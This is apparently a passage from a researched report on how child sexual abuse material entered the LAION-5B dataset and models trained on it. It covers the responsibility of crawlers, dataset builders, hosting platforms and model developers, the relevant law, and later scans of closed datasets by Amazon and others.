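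A web-scale dataset would also be a harder test than the ones OpenAI describes, because abuse images are so rare in it. If LAION-5B contained exactly the 3,226 suspected entries from the audit, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one harmless image in 10,000 would find about 2,900 of them and raise about 585,000 false alarms. Only one flag in 200 would be correct. A builder could drop every flagged image and lose just 0.01% of the dataset. Reviewing the flagged images would be much harder, but OpenAI approves only organisations that have a way to review them and report abuse to NCMEC.

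## Who was responsible

Before a photograph in LAION-5B was used to train an image generator, a website hosted it, Common Crawl recorded the page, LAION downloaded the image and listed its address, Hugging Face hosted the list, and the generator's developer downloaded the image again. Each of them could have caught some of the abuse images, but after the Stanford audit several said that doing so was someone else's responsibility.

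### The websites and Common Crawl

The known abuse images came from many kinds of site, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory. These sites had the most direct control, because deleting an image at its source breaks every link to it. Many large platforms already compare new uploads with lists of known CSAM. Thiel told Hendrix that such checks miss images posted before the platform began scanning and images that a hotline fingerprinted only after they were uploaded. A web crawl picks up both, because it includes pages ten or more years old. Thiel suggested that platforms rescan what they already store.

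US law does not require companies to look for CSAM, but they must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC once they become aware of it. Hosts usually remove material quickly when notified. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and the average take-down time was 2.6 days, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The weak point was therefore probably detection. Thiel's explanation of why detection failed was an assumption that gave the platforms the benefit of the doubt, and he had not measured how many of the images were old uploads.

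Common Crawl had less material in which to find abuse images, since it mostly saves the code of web pages and rarely keeps images. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) quotes its executive director, Rich Skrenta, as saying it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan and filter the data before using it. This matched the organisation's general policy. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) quotes Common Crawl's director as saying that classifying content is up to the people who use the archive. A researcher who wants to measure hate speech in a country, for example, needs an archive that still contains it.

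That is a good reason to keep hate speech, but it hardly applies to links to CSAM, because ordinary researchers cannot legally open them. Common Crawl's staff also already make an exception to its policy by intervening manually against spam that could trap the crawler.

It is less clear what Common Crawl could have achieved. It could most easily have compared image links with a list of known addresses of abuse images. When LAION tried this in 2024 with hashed addresses from the IWF, it found one match in the whole dataset. An older list might have matched more, if hotlines drop addresses once the images are gone. Anything more thorough would have required Common Crawl to download billions of images, and it had three employees when Baack studied it.

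Baack argues that Common Crawl and AI developers share the responsibility. He studied text generators, but his reasoning also fits image datasets, because Common Crawl now presents itself as a building block for AI while supplying data that others must filter before use. He suggests that its terms of use could require developers to credit the archive and document their safeguards. He also wants developers to create or support independent intermediaries that would filter the archive and keep the filters up to date. An intermediary with access to hash lists could have checked the images once for everyone.

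Common Crawl does not seem to have announced any screening for CSAM since 2023. In a later dispute with publishers over deletion, which PPC Land reported, Skrenta said the organisation had always acted in line with its mission.

### The warnings before the audit

LAION had reason to expect illegal material well before Stanford began its work. In October 2021, two months after the release of LAION-400M, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe published an audit of that dataset, *Multimodal datasets*. They found pornography, depictions of rape, racist slurs and demeaning stereotypes. They did not measure CSAM, but they showed that LAION's filtering left in a great deal of extreme content.

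In the same year, a researcher asked on LAION's public Discord server how the project handled illegal data. Richard Vencu, its lead engineer, replied that distributing a link to such an image might count as illegal. LAION had tried to remove these links, he wrote, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media. In March 2022, LAION released LAION-5B, which was 14 times larger, and again relied on its own filter.

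Google also decided in 2022 not to release its image generator Imagen, which it had trained partly on LAION-400M. It cited an audit that had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the dataset. Thiel's report credits Imagen's developers with that audit, but the findings closely resemble those of Birhane and her co-authors, so Google may have been repeating their warning.

In August 2022 someone reported an entry in LAION-5B to Hugging Face because its text seemed to concern the sexual abuse of children. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who noticed the exchange, called the seven-month delay "highly questionable". He also found a suspicious entry, and his tip led Thiel to investigate.

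After Champandard raised the matter publicly, Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, objected to attacks on the company's staff. She wrote that people had spent a lot of time and energy looking for CSAM and had found none. Finding none was weak evidence that the dataset was clean, because US law prevented almost everyone from searching it properly.

Hugging Face told 404 Media that its staff cannot see a dataset before someone uploads it, that users are responsible for their uploads, and that the platform scans content and acts on reports. It also said the problem was harder because LAION-5B held links, not images. That is its best argument, since a tool that scans image files will find nothing in a table of web addresses. But it doesn't excuse the seven months during which Hugging Face and LAION had a report about a specific entry. In his report, Thiel asked the company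 to build better ways to report and remove such links.

### LAION's defence

LAION defended itself in a December 2023 statement, saying that it offered only links, that it served research, and that it had developed "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content before release.

The first point is accurate about what LAION published but leaves out how it built the dataset. LAION's software downloaded the images to compare them with their captions, so LAION had each file when a check against known CSAM would have been easiest. Thiel told Hendrix that if LAION had consulted a child safety organisation, it could have filtered out effectively all known CSAM while assembling the dataset.

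He was probably too optimistic. In the 2024 clean-up, the hash lists from C3P and the IWF matched at most about half of the suspect entries, and in 2021 those lists were presumably shorter. Perceptual hashes would have caught more, but LAION would have needed a special arrangement to check billions of images with PhotoDNA. A hotline might also have refused to share its lists with a little-known group of volunteers. But LAION does not appear to have consulted any child safety experts at the start, and even an incomplete check could have removed hundreds of links.

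LAION's research purpose is a weaker defence, because it let anyone download the list under a licence that allowed commercial use. Thiel told O'Brien and Hadero that a scrape of the entire internet should have stayed within a research operation, "if anything", and needed much more rigorous attention before being released openly.

Thiel thought it was good that LAION had tried to filter the dataset, but called the attempt "not nearly enough". LAION had moved closer to this view by August 2024, when it wrote that it took full accountability for the accuracy of its publications and recommended that others use hash lists. It also pointed out that a non-profit with limited resources could not clean up the public web alone. That is true, but checking one dataset is a much smaller task.

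### Stability AI, Runway and version 1.5

In response to the audit, Stability AI told 404 Media that the company Runway had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, that Thiel had examined the dataset as a whole, and that Stability AI had trained its own models on a filtered subset.

Runway published version 1.5, but Stability AI was closely involved. It paid for the computing power used to produce the dataset and train the model, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). When Runway released the model in October 2022, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property, but later withdrew the request. In the thread about the dispute, *Report : Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face asked both companies to explain themselves publicly. Stability AI was more willing to be associated with the model before the audit than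 after it. In May 2023 it told the US Congress that it had "collaborated with research partners" to release Stable Diffusion (Stability AI, 2023).

The second answer is fair, since no version of the model was trained on the whole dataset. IEEE Spectrum overstates the evidence when it describes every model trained on the dataset as trained on CSAM.

The third answer fits version 2.0 and later, but the model cards for the earlier versions list no filter for explicit images.

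Thiel put much of the blame on the decision to train the early models on explicit images together with pictures of children. LAION had tagged explicit content, including most of the abuse images that the audit found, so the developers could have removed most of that material by dropping the tagged images.

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, had identified the same problem a year before the audit. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote when the company released Stable Diffusion 2.0, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. By then version 1.5 had been public for about a month, and anyone could keep a copy.

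In his report Thiel asked platforms to stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. He told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of models derived from it, and that most of the harm came from the models, not the dataset. Withdrawing LAION-5B had no effect on these models. In August 2024 IEEE Spectrum cited Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, who found that users had downloaded version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in a month. When asked why it still hosted the model, Hugging Face did not answer directly, but said that it did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use a safer variant.

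Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model itself. According to ABC News, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still available. The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part, but Runway did not mention child safety as a reason.

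Another large model-sharing site still offered version 1.5 and hundreds of derivatives that August. Its spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that the site did not know what data had gone into the model and would remove the model only on evidence of misuse. It is hard to accept that the site did not know, because the model's card lists LAION's data.

Lloyd Richardson of C3P pointed out to O'Brien and Hadero that nobody can recall the copies on private computers. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn proposed that child safety groups fingerprint misused models as they do images, so that platforms could recognise them. An exact fingerprint would identify only unaltered copies, because further training changes the file and therefore its fingerprint. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* calls on hosting sites to remove models trained on CSAM or able to create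 it, a rule that would not depend on recognising a particular file.

### The law on images, links and models

It is uncertain whether any of these organisations broke the law. When legislators wrote most of the relevant laws, they had in mind only the holding of abuse images, not publishing links to them or training models on them.

US federal law forbids knowingly possessing CSAM, including stored data that a computer can convert into an image. A laboratory that had downloaded the images in LAION-5B may not have known that some were illegal. Thiel told Hendrix that the law usually focuses on more intentional conduct than having a thousand such images among almost six billion. After his report, a laboratory that kept its copy would have found it harder to claim that it did not know.

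In 2023 it was unclear how US law would treat a list of links to illegal images, and 404 Media found no precedent on who is responsible when a scraping tool collects such images. Senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill that year, the STOP CSAM Act, that would make it a crime for online services to knowingly "promote or facilitate" child sexual exploitation. Civil liberties groups objected that those words were too broad. LAION is based in Germany, so German law would matter at least as much as US law. LAION's own statement referred only to data protection.

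The closest American precedent on responsibility for training comes from privacy cases. By 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had used "algorithm disgorgement" in five cases, making companies delete models they had built on improperly obtained data. 404 Media's examples involve children's voice recordings and a weight-loss app. The same remedy could remove a model from a company's servers, but not the copies that millions of people had already downloaded.

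Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained an offence covering AI models made or adapted to create CSAM. A general image generator with some abuse images in its training data would not obviously fit that description. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can produce such material. American developers had no equivalent permission.

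The American duty to report child sexual abuse material can discourage companies from looking for it, because a company that never looks has nothing to report. "Companies just don't want to know," Marcus Rogers, a cybersecurity specialist at Purdue University, told 404 Media. The threat of prosecution may discourage people from collecting such images deliberately, but it can also discourage developers from checking what they have collected by accident.

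### Open and closed datasets

Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, defended the open release as fair and told O'Brien and Hadero that AI would also be safer if the whole public could benefit from it. After the audit, LAION stood by its earlier argument that outsiders can find and correct faults in an open dataset.

Thiel partly agreed. He had expected people to treat his findings as an argument against open-source AI, but he could do the audit only because LAION had published its data. He wanted outsiders to be able to audit closed datasets too, and regretted that later versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training.

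Openness allowed the audit, but LAION-5B was public for 21 months before anyone published a count of the abuse material in it. Releasing a model also differs from releasing a dataset. Thiel noted that a company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests, check the output and improve these controls later. It can no longer do this for copies of a model it has released.

Evidence from closed datasets began to appear in 2026, and the first accounts of it were misleading. Almost all of Amazon's reports to NCMEC about its training data turned out to be mistakes. Amazon later gave these figures for 2025:

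| Result of Amazon's scan | Number |
|---|---|
| Images and videos reported to NCMEC | 1,098,047 |
| False alarms, later retracted | 1,093,671 |
| CSAM confirmed by human reviewers | 4,376 |

Amazon deliberately set its matching tool to flag too much, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). Amazon says it removed all the flagged items before training its models. The 4,376 confirmed items came from "billions of pieces" of public content, a total too imprecise for an exact comparison with LAION-5B. But both datasets contained a few thousand abuse images or videos among billions of items, which supports Thiel's suspicion that closed datasets have the same problem.

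Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had also found potential CSAM when scanning their training data, and that they had reported it. Meta said it scans its training data but did not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data in 2025, excluding Amazon's. That figure is hard to reconcile with the "handful of reports" an NCMEC official described in January 2026. Amazon's experience also shows that a report can be a false alarm.

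The Amazon case also shows how little outsiders can learn about a closed dataset. Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's reporting form, and for six months journalists and politicians took the reports as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn criticised NCMEC for its ambiguous form and Amazon for sending NCMEC a huge number of reports with almost no detail. NCMEC told her it had learned of the false alarms only a week before Bloomberg's story.

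Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the 4,376 confirmed items, so NCMEC can follow them up. NCMEC also noted better reports from the company in early 2026. However, independent researchers still cannot search Amazon's training data for abuse images that its scan missed.
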